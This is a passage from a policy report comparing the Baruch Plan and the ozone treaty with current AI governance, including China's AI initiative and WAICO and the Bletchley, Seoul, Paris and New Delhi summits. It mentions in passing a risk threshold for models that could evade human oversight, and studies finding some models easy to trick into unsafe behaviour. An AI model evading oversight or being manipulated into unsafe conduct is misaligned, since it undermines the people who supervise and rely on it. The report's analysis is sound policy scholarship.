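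American motives were more mixed, so there is no single answer to whether the United States was sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the report's drafters believed their plan could work. Baruch, who amended it, was at best weakly committed to it, and one historian thinks he designed his version as propaganda. Truman was interested in early 1946 but lost interest within months as he came to see Soviet foreign policy as aggressive. By the middle of the year, his administration was negotiating mainly so that the Soviet Union would be blamed for failure. Even Oppenheimer had changed his mind by 1947, when he urged the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

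Moscow was right that the terms would have preserved the American monopoly for some time. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so if the stages had taken more than about three years, the monopoly would have lasted longer under the plan than it did without it. But many American officials did not think they needed a treaty to stay ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. This confidence gave Washington little reason to make concessions for an agreement.

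Better terms would probably not have rescued the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make it fail. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. The two countries were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a fair exchange would have been easier to find if the two had been equally strong. The danger was still real, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads.

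### The ozone treaty and DuPont

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields the earth from ultraviolet light. American consumers turned against CFC sprays, and the US government then banned most of them. European governments did not. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market as a result, while European companies such as Britain's ICI went on selling CFCs for sprays.

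At a conference in Vienna in 1985, the United States and its allies won a resolution to negotiate a binding treaty by 1987. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on the history by the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, reports that European industry opposed the resolution and that many governments were "at best unenthusiastic". Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands helped pass the resolution.

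DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had resisted regulation for a decade, but in September 1986 it announced that it would support international limits. European producers feared that DuPont had made a breakthrough on substitutes and now wanted a treaty to create a market for them.

They were right that DuPont had a commercial interest. The company had been cutting prices for its main CFCs and earning little from them. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large chemical companies could make them. At five times the old price, a producer selling 40 per cent of the old volume would double its revenue. Customers would not pay such prices while CFCs remained legal, so the new market depended on governments restricting CFCs. Dialogue Earth adds that DuPont had identified one leading alternative in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980.

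There is less evidence that DuPont had made a breakthrough on CFC substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe describe its progress as limited, and the company had stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when the scientific case against CFCs seemed to be weakening. They also think European producers had the same long-term interest in a market for substitutes as DuPont.

American policy did not simply follow DuPont's wishes either. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to end CFC production within about ten years, while DuPont preferred twenty or thirty and backed the treaty partly to avoid stricter rules at home. European policy was open to the same suspicion, since *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) names both DuPont and ICI as companies that helped shape their governments' negotiating positions.

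DuPont's interest had no bearing on whether CFCs destroyed ozone, which scientists could measure. In the early 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, larger than any model had predicted. Researchers were still arguing about the cause of the hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Aircraft measurements soon afterwards linked it to chlorine, and in March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere. A European official who had dismissed the danger because an American company would profit from the remedy would have been wrong.

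### Why agreement came anyway

Alarm over the ozone hole helped governments agree on the treaty, even before scientists had explained the hole. The CFC industry had also admitted that it could develop substitutes within about five years, so governments could accept limits without expecting their citizens to give up refrigerators. CFCs were only a small part of a refrigerator's cost, so even a large rise in their price mattered little to buyers.

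Trade rules made it costly to stay out of the ozone treaty. *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances*, a timeline of the case, records that the US Congress threatened unilateral cuts and trade bans. The treaty barred members from importing the controlled chemicals from countries that had not joined. A country could therefore no longer hope to stay out, keep producing and take over the markets that members had abandoned. This eased the worry in both the United States and Europe that the other side would gain more. DuPont's support had depended on assurances that no provision would give its European competitors an advantage.

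The first commitment was also modest. Governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production by the end of the century, and did not agree to a complete phase-out until they met in London in 1990, when the evidence was much stronger. No country had to expose military secrets or disarm before the others did. Under the Baruch Plan, by contrast, the Soviet Union would have taken its largest risk near the beginning, when trust was lowest. In both cases, the order of the steps probably mattered as much as the final goal.

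Poorer countries had a separate complaint. Rich countries used more than 80 per cent of the world's CFCs and their companies would sell the replacements, while small producers elsewhere would lose their business. The London agreement created a fund to help developing countries switch away from CFCs and vaguely promised them access to technology. Rich countries refused to make patent licensing compulsory, so the big producers kept much of their advantage. The fund is the kind of compensation that Fearon thinks can rescue an unequal bargain.

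DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some substitutes. Electronics companies switched to cleaning with water instead of waiting for a new chemical. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the treaty has ended 99 per cent of world production of the chemicals it covers.

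### How far the comparisons with AI hold

The nuclear comparison is by far the more common of the two. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI, unlike a bomb, has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, and that software is hard to detect. Hatz replies that even where the comparison fails, it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. One work in the review, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

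In 1946 the United States had the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union did not, whereas today China's best AI models trail the American ones by some months, so a limit on AI now would preserve a lead rather than a monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it is sure it can strike back after an attack, but nobody knows of a similar point for AI. This makes a gap of months more worrying than it sounds. Everyone at the UN in 1946 also knew what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, while governments today still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. The Baruch Plan is also a single case, and a few different decisions might have changed its outcome.

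The ozone comparison fails in other ways. The United States and Western Europe were military allies, and neither feared that the other would turn a lead in refrigerants against it. CFCs were an ageing product with thin profits, and fewer than half a dozen companies would make most of the replacements. Some of the world's largest companies are staking their growth on AI, and nobody can offer them a substitute that does the same work without the risk. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the ozone bargain would work even for climate change, where the costs of action fall more heavily on particular industries. The chemists could also send an aircraft into the ozone hole to measure the chlorine there, an advantage that AI researchers lack.

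## China's Global AI Governance Initiative and its proposed world organization

In October 2023, Chinese president Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting in Beijing of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative is a short list of principles, some of which concern AI safety, while others condemn policies that plainly include American export controls, though the text names no country. China followed it with an action plan in July 2025 and an intergovernmental organization in Shanghai, which 29 countries founded in July 2026.

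China's critics suspect that it wants to lead developing countries, spread standards that suit Chinese companies and state control, and escape U.S. export controls. They do not accuse it of trying to preserve a lead in frontier AI, because it trails there.

### What China proposed in 2023

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* includes passages on privacy, bias and ethical review that resemble those in many other AI declarations.

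| Provision | What China asks for | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk-based testing** | Tests and management that vary with how risky an AI system is | Safety |
| **Human control** | AI that people can always control, review, monitor and trace | Safety |
| **Misuse** | Joint work against terrorists and criminals who use AI, and military restraint, above all by major powers | Safety |
| **Equal rights** | Every country may develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or "social system" | US policy |
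| **Exclusive groups and monopolies** | No ideological blocs, and no "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain | US policy |
| **Open source** | Countries share AI knowledge and make the technology available on open-source terms | Access to AI |
| **Sovereignty** | Suppliers obey local laws, and nobody uses AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another country | Safety and state control |
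| **United Nations** | UN discussions on an institution to govern AI, with more say for developing countries | Who makes the rules |

The safety provisions were close to what Western governments were proposing at the time. In the guest column *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Sihao Huang, then a doctoral student at Oxford, compared them to British and American plans for evaluating models and managing risk. He also noted that the official English version uses "security" where earlier Chinese statements had "safety". Both words translate the Chinese *ānquán*, so the change may mean little, though Huang thought it could signal a turn towards more practical concerns.

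The provisions on equal rights, exclusive groups and monopolies would rule out most of what Washington was doing to limit Chinese AI. If every country has an equal right to develop AI whatever its social system, then Communist rule does not justify denying China chips. The phrase "unilateral coercive measures" fits the American chip controls better than any other measure then in force.

Some provisions have more than one possible purpose. Most governments would accept that a company selling AI abroad must obey local law, and would like to stop foreign disinformation. But the initiative also opposes using AI to interfere in another country's "social order", and Chinese officials could apply that phrase to a foreign chatbot that criticizes the Communist Party. The open-source provision would help any country that is behind in AI. It is also hard to reconcile with the initiative's promise that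 people will always be able to monitor and trace AI, because a developer that publishes a model's parameters can no longer see who runs it or take it back.

For the United Nations, China proposed a gradual approach in which governments decide by consensus and respect the differences between their policies. Because consensus would let any participant block a rule, China could not use the process to impose standards on the United States, and no one could use it to impose them on China.

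### What the timing shows

Washington tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, and Xi announced the initiative the next day. Two weeks later, Britain held the first of the Western-led AI safety summits. The timing is not strong evidence of China's motive, though it makes the initiative look like a countermove to the controls and the summit.

China had been making the complaint about chips for almost a year. Huang points to a paper on AI ethics that the Chinese Foreign Ministry submitted in Geneva in November 2022, a month after the first American controls. The paper denounced the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology. In July 2023 the Chinese ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" to achieve technological hegemony. Chinese officials would probably have included the complaint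 in the initiative whatever Washington did on the 17th.

The British summit may better explain why China announced the initiative in October. Huang thinks this helped China set the tone beforehand. China would have had reason to speak first whether it wanted to weaken the summit or cared about AI rules and wanted the participants to consider its views.

### From principles to an organization

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, China released a longer document, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). Most of its 13 points are about development, including data centres, energy, industrial uses and training for poorer countries. The tenth, on safety, calls for risk assessments, testing, traceability, and shared information and emergency responses when threats appear. Another point suggests that leading AI countries set up platforms for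 recognizing each other's safety assessments. Mutual recognition would be useful because a model that passed a test in one country would not need to repeat it in another, and the two countries' testers would have to agree on what counts as a pass.

The plan treats the United States more mildly than the 2023 initiative did. In it, China asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and leaves out the earlier attack on coercive measures. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, noted that the plan avoids naming any country. China backed three established technical standards bodies: the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. China also called the UN the "main channel" for governance and supported two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue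 on AI Governance.

At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). He warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business's *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

Chinese scientific societies joined the campaign in April 2026, when 16 affiliates of the China Association for Science and Technology, a state-backed umbrella body, issued a statement that made security the "baseline requirement" for AI research and governance. According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026), they also opposed "technological hegemony" and "academic barriers". The statement followed a dispute in March, when a leading international AI conference barred some Chinese scholars from submitting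 papers, citing a US sanctions list, and several Chinese scientific groups announced a boycott.

In June the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in France without inviting China and discussed offering American AI systems only to trusted allies. Quartz reported that while they met, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a world AI organization open to any country, and an economic official, Zhao Haibing, criticized "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches". The G7's discussion made China's complaint about exclusive groups more persuasive than it had been in 2023.

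### The organization as it stands

Wang signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, along with representatives of 28 other countries. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Eight more countries signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The membership list comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy.

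| Region | Founding members, 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| **Asia and Russia** | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| **Africa** | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
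| **Americas** | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| **Europe and the Caucasus** | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By early August, no member of the G7 or the European Union had joined, nor had India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico or Saudi Arabia. Thailand was not on the list either, although its prime minister spoke at the conference's opening ceremony.

A Council makes the organization's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC lists three priorities: building AI skills and capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need AI products with suppliers, and supporting the UN. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a body of mostly post-Soviet states, gives a more technical description. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonizing technical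 standards, making systems work together and supporting open source among the main functions. Nobody has described a power to inspect laboratories, limit training or punish members.

In August the organization had not yet settled its leadership, and little was known about its funding. It is independent of the UN, although in 2023 China had wanted discussions "within the United Nations framework". UN Secretary-General António Guterres did not treat it as a rival. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called it a "natural development" of Xi's initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI.

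### How Americans and Europeans read the proposals

The US government stated its view before Li proposed the organization. The international chapter of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, has a section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The plan criticizes "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct that do not match American values. It recommends that American diplomats use international and standard-setting bodies to "counter authoritarian influence", as quoted in Tech Policy Press's *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*.

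The same chapter calls for the United States to spread its AI systems, hardware and standards around the world. Washington was therefore openly pursuing the kind of influence it suspected China of seeking. Krasner studied similar disputes over whose common rules to adopt. *Reading between the lines*, from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, welcomed the plan's aim of countering China in these bodies but criticized its antagonistic tone towards America's partners.

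The United States went further in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* noted that this was a change of tone for Washington. Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

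This policy covered the UN's own efforts as well as China's, so distrust of China cannot fully explain it. The administration also doubted that AI posed much danger. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts that Kratsios, in the Security Council speech, described existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation". A government with that view has little to gain from an agreement, so American officials might have refused even if they had been fully convinced that China was sincere.

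Independent American analysts have focused more on China's long-term aims. Liza Tobin, whose analysis of Xi's global governance strategy is cited by Geopolitical Monitor, argues that such moves are part of a systematic effort to reshape international institutions in China's favour. Her argument is about Chinese diplomacy in general, so it gives a reason to expect this motive in AI but cannot show that the motive explains any particular provision.

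European critics have paid more attention to state control. Michael Caster works on China for ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organization. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a Slovak think tank's collection of expert views, he argues that China can use the new organization to train officials, convene governments and set technical standards even if it doesn't replace existing bodies, and that members can then promote Chinese approaches elsewhere. He thinks respecting "cyber sovereignty" means in practice letting governments control what their citizens can see and say online. He also concedes that China's leadership of AI governance is still mostly an aspiration.

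*China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), from the British research institute Chatham House, gives a similar reading of "human control". It argues that in China the phrase effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. This is probably only part of the meaning. In his July 2026 speech, reprinted in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026), Xi spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control". The Chair's Statement from the same conference warned that frontier models could threaten power grids and banks, and asked for limits on what AI agents may decide by themselves. These concerns would make sense to a safety researcher in any country.

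Other experts expect China to gain more from trade than from rule-making. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, thinks China wants its open-weight models to become the world's default. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, suspects that the organization will mostly combine projects China already runs with individual countries. She thinks it could give China dependable supporters at the UN and a way to sell AI abroad, and that Chinese norms might spread more through the models and infrastructure than through official documents.

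### Beijing's reply and the view from developing countries

Chinese officials answer that their proposals are open to everyone and Washington's are not. Xi told the 2026 conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and opposed "overstretching" national security to put one country's safety above that of others. An opinion piece from the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) called Western suspicion "more reflex than reasoned" and said the organization would impose no ideological conditions on members and would give companies voting rights. SESEC's account of the founding agreement a year later mentions only the Council and the Secretariat.

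Developing countries have their own reasons to take part. The United States and China together have about nine-tenths of the world's computing capacity, according to a Stanford estimate that Quartz cites. Governments elsewhere mostly have to choose whose AI to use, and many have been left out of the groups where rich countries discuss AI rules. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said the organization could become a leading international institution. South Africa sent its science minister to sign.

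Joining does not mean that these governments accept China's ideas about the internet or its complaints about chips. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are democracies with their own policies on speech and technology, and as far as anyone knows, membership places few burdens on them. Blablová adds that rapid changes in American policy on access to models have made China look like the more predictable partner. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* reported that India, which also presents itself as a voice for developing countries, stayed out. Huang warned in 2023 that giving developing countries a voice only in bodies where China has too much influence would harm fairness and representation, and urged Western governments to offer them fair access to AI as well.

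### What the proposals would cost each side

If Washington had accepted the 2023 initiative in full, it would have had to end its chip controls, which Chan thinks have slowed Chinese AI. China could have confirmed within weeks that the controls had ended by placing orders. In return, China would have promised to test its AI systems, keep them under human control, and not use them to manipulate opinion abroad, but nobody would have checked whether it kept those promises. Gromyko's 1946 plan was similarly lopsided because it traded American bombs largely for Soviet promises.

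China would also have made few concessions beyond those it was already making. By 2023 its regulators had an auditing system and a database of AI incidents, and Huang called the country's AI rules arguably the most ambitious anywhere. The rules burden Chinese companies, which is some evidence that Beijing takes AI risks seriously. But they are also meant to control information inside China, so they do not show how much weight Beijing gives to dangers that other countries share.

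China has made such promises before without changing its conduct. In 2021 it signed a UNESCO declaration calling for an end to mass surveillance, a pledge that Huang says would have banned China's own practices. According to an editor's note in his essay, the call for open-source AI came soon after Chinese regulators blocked the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The open-source provision costs Chinese companies revenue. García Herrero argues that when anyone can run a model for free, its developer cannot charge much for it, and she notes that Chinese AI companies have struggled to turn technical success into profit. But she also thinks the low prices hurt American rivals, so China might accept the lost revenue even if it only wanted an advantage. China's commitment to the provision may soon face a harder test. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed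 with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models.

The aid also costs China money, though not much. The 5,000 training places come to 1,000 a year, or about 28 for each of the other 36 members if China gave them to no one else. A government would fund this whether it wanted safer AI everywhere or grateful allies.

By the standard of the earlier worked example, the initiative is easy to propose whether or not China is sincere, so it should have barely changed a careful American reader's opinion. China could make a more informative offer by publishing safety tests of its leading models, admitting foreign inspectors to its laboratories, or giving the organization's other members the power to outvote it.

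The evidence for the three suspicions is uneven. China clearly wants to lead developing countries, and Xi says as much when he calls the organization an answer to the "call of the Global South". It is less clear how much this will help China. The organization's 37 members make up 19 per cent of the UN's 193, so even if they always voted together, they would need many others to pass a resolution.

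China also wants relief from export controls, as the 2023 text shows. The new organization can do little about that because the United States is not a member, and a vote in Shanghai could not oblige it to sell chips. At most, China can expect more diplomatic pressure on Washington and perhaps a larger market for Chinese alternatives.

The suspicion about standards is plausible, but less evidence supports it so far. The headquarters is in Shanghai, China wrote the original proposal, and SESEC observes that most members have limited technical abilities, so Chinese experts could end up doing most of the drafting. However, the 2025 plan sends standards to established international bodies that include Western countries. Outsiders will be able to judge the suspicion much better once the Council's voting rules and first working groups are public. Some Chinese influence over standards might even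 make AI safer. Blablová cites studies finding that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, and thinks the organization could help if it encouraged stricter testing.

### The two UN resolutions of 2024

The two governments had supported each other's proposals only a year before Washington's rejection. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus an American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, with China as a co-sponsor. In July it adopted, also by consensus, a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored.

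If either government had assumed the other was acting in bad faith, it probably would not have endorsed the other's resolution. The resolutions also show that the two countries could agree on wording about both safety and development. Agreement was easy partly because neither resolution is binding, so the United States did not have to change its chip controls and China did not have to open its laboratories to outsiders.

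Between those votes and Kratsios's speech in September 2025, the US position changed more than China's. China had added the plan for a separate organization, but its 2025 Action Plan was gentler towards the United States than its 2023 initiative. The Biden administration had co-sponsored China's resolution despite the 2023 initiative, whereas the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, objected to global AI governance no matter who proposed it.

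## The Western-led AI safety summits and institutes

Two weeks after Xi announced China's initiative, Britain hosted the first of four international AI summits. South Korea, France and India hosted the others. The first two summits focused on the dangers of frontier AI and led to a network of government testing bodies that formed without China. This gives some support to the Chinese complaint that a few rich countries are writing the rules for everyone. But China endorsed the main declaration at three of the four summits, including the one in Paris, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

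| Summit and text | Who agreed | China | United States and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park, November 2023:** declaration on frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Agreed | Agreed |
| **Bletchley Park:** statement on safety testing | 10 countries and the EU | Did not agree | Agreed |
| **Seoul, May 2024:** leaders' declaration and plan for a network | The same 10 countries and the EU | Not invited to the session | Agreed |
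| **Seoul:** ministers' statement | 27 countries and the EU | Took part but did not agree | Agreed |
| **Paris, February 2025:** statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 57 countries, the EU and others | Agreed | Refused |
| **New Delhi, February 2026:** declaration on AI's impact | 86 countries and two organizations at first | Agreed | Agreed |

### Bletchley Park: China in the room, for the most part

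The British government initially described its summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", the Financial Times reported, and then decided to invite China. Members of the governing party objected. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) says that Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to her successor, Rishi Sunak, asking him to reconsider. In her letter, which the South China Morning Post quoted, she said that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed there. Sunak answered in a speech, quoted by MR Online, that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* reports that some experts saw the summit as a rare chance to include China, which would probably be shut out of other important venues, such as the G7.

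Sunak lost some support in his own party by inviting China, which is modest evidence that he wanted more than a Western club. But the invitation also let him present the summit as global.

On the first day, China joined the United States, the EU and the other participants in endorsing the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or because people fail to control them. Governments promised to study these risks together and develop their own policies in response, but accepted no limits or inspections. China's delegate, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui, repeated the Chinese initiative's call to share AI on open-source terms.

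The second day was more exclusive. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies, eight of them American, backed a plan for governments to test new models before and after release. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), each government would make sure outsiders evaluated models developed in its own country. It would work with other governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", and they would develop shared standards "in due course".

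It is unclear whether Britain kept China out of this agreement. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had said that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions. Yet according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), the Chinese ministry said Wu did attend a ministerial meeting that day, although he was missing from the official photograph and Britain's list of participants. The ministry declined to say why China had not backed the testing plan.

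### Seoul: the same eleven

Six months later, the ten countries and the EU met again in Seoul as a leaders' group. They issued a declaration and announced a network of testing institutes. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* notes that the hosts, South Korea and Britain, invited China only to the next day's meeting of ministers. China therefore could not have signed the leaders' texts.

China could have signed the ministers' statement but did not. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that Chinese officials attended in person and took part in the safety discussions. The ministers who signed agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, for example if it could evade human oversight or help terrorists make biological weapons.

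Kong's *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025) explains that Beijing saw the framework as excluding China and the views of developing countries. This was true of the leaders' group, which had no low-income member. The criticism is less convincing for the ministers' statement, whose signatories, listed in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), include India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

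Chinese companies were less cautious than their government about signing safety commitments. In Seoul, sixteen AI developers, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks defining when a model would be too dangerous to release. Two more Chinese companies joined later. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic version organized by an industry alliance guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

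### Paris and New Delhi: the sides change places

France broadened the third summit's agenda, and safety became a smaller part of it. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mostly about access, open models, jobs, energy and market concentration. It commends the work of the first two summits but does not ask developers for anything new on safety. China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, and signed along with 56 other countries (the published list has 58 entries, but Estonia appears twice). Six of the 28 countries at Bletchley are missing from the list: Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United States.

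China's signature is weak evidence that it cared about safety. The statement supported open models and a larger role for the UN, both of which China had long favored, and listed China's World AI Conference among the next milestones.

Britain said that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on governance and avoided hard questions about national security. A minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this in a letter to a member of the House of Lords five months later. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to find anything in the statement that the government would disagree with.

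The United States gave no reason, though RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* mentions speculation that the administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusivity. Vice President JD Vance had set out the administration's general view in a speech hours earlier. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) quotes him as saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In a passage transcribed on Dailymotion, he said that the people who most aggressively demand regulation often have an "incumbent advantage in the market", and that leaders should ask whether a safety rule would benefit the public or the incumbent.

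Chinese critics express the same suspicion, but of a country rather than of large companies. Vance was also suspicious of China. According to DW, he said that partnering with such a regime meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* reported that he also promised to protect American chip technology from foreign adversaries.

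A year later in New Delhi, China, the United States and Britain all endorsed the same declaration, although the American delegate rejected global governance of AI there. They could agree on the text because it required almost nothing of them. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later counted 91 countries and organizations that had endorsed it. China, India's strategic rival, was "all but absent" from the summit itself, according to Time.

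### The institutes and their network

The summits' most lasting product is a set of government bodies that test AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at Bletchley, and by February 2025 ten jurisdictions had one. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the British and American institutes as evaluating models from companies in their countries, for example to see whether they give dangerous help with biology or cyberattacks. The institutes also study "safety cases", which are structured arguments by a developer that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

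The leaders in Seoul wanted the institutes to form a network "among key partners". The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) suggests that members could work together to share information about models and incidents, build tests, and promote the adoption of international standards. It also mentions "research security", which usually means keeping sensitive work away from hostile states. The United States was the network's first chair.

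The Trump administration then largely dismantled the foreign aid agency through which Washington was to provide $3.8 million of the $11 million it had promised the network. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, keeping many of its functions. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. None of the three names still includes the word "safety", but the American one now includes "standards", which would do little to reassure a Chinese official who worries about standards.

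### China's own institute

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was among the first to propose a network of safety institutes. At Bletchley, he said that every country should have something like a safety institute and that the institutes should work together, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. Several Chinese groups later competed to become the national institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit.

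The association is a coalition of existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues found that its main job is to represent China abroad. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, its website was only in English, and it did not test models, although some of its members did. Its English name puts safety before development, reversing the order in its Chinese name. Its launch document nonetheless goes further than the Paris statement, since it includes proposals for agreed red lines and early warning thresholds for AI that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

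Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented the association as China's equivalent of the Western institutes and urged the major AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. Singer and colleagues believe that its leading experts are sincerely worried and that the government backed it mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. The experts may have needed that diplomatic motive to get an institute at all.

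Americans have had little to do with the association. Washington has placed the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it, and many American policymakers fear that technical cooperation would improve China's military capabilities. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and politics, is sceptical of Chinese safety policy more generally. It quotes an official commentary saying that a Chinese risk framework will help to "gain international trust" and prepare Chinese AI to expand abroad. Its charge that China uses safety work to win markets is nearly the same as the one Chinese critics make against the Western institutes.

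### From defining the danger to controlling the market

Chinese complaints about closed groups can be combined into an argument with three premises: a small group of countries defines what counts as dangerous, it writes the tests, and it later makes passing them a condition of selling AI in its markets. The evidence for each premise is different.

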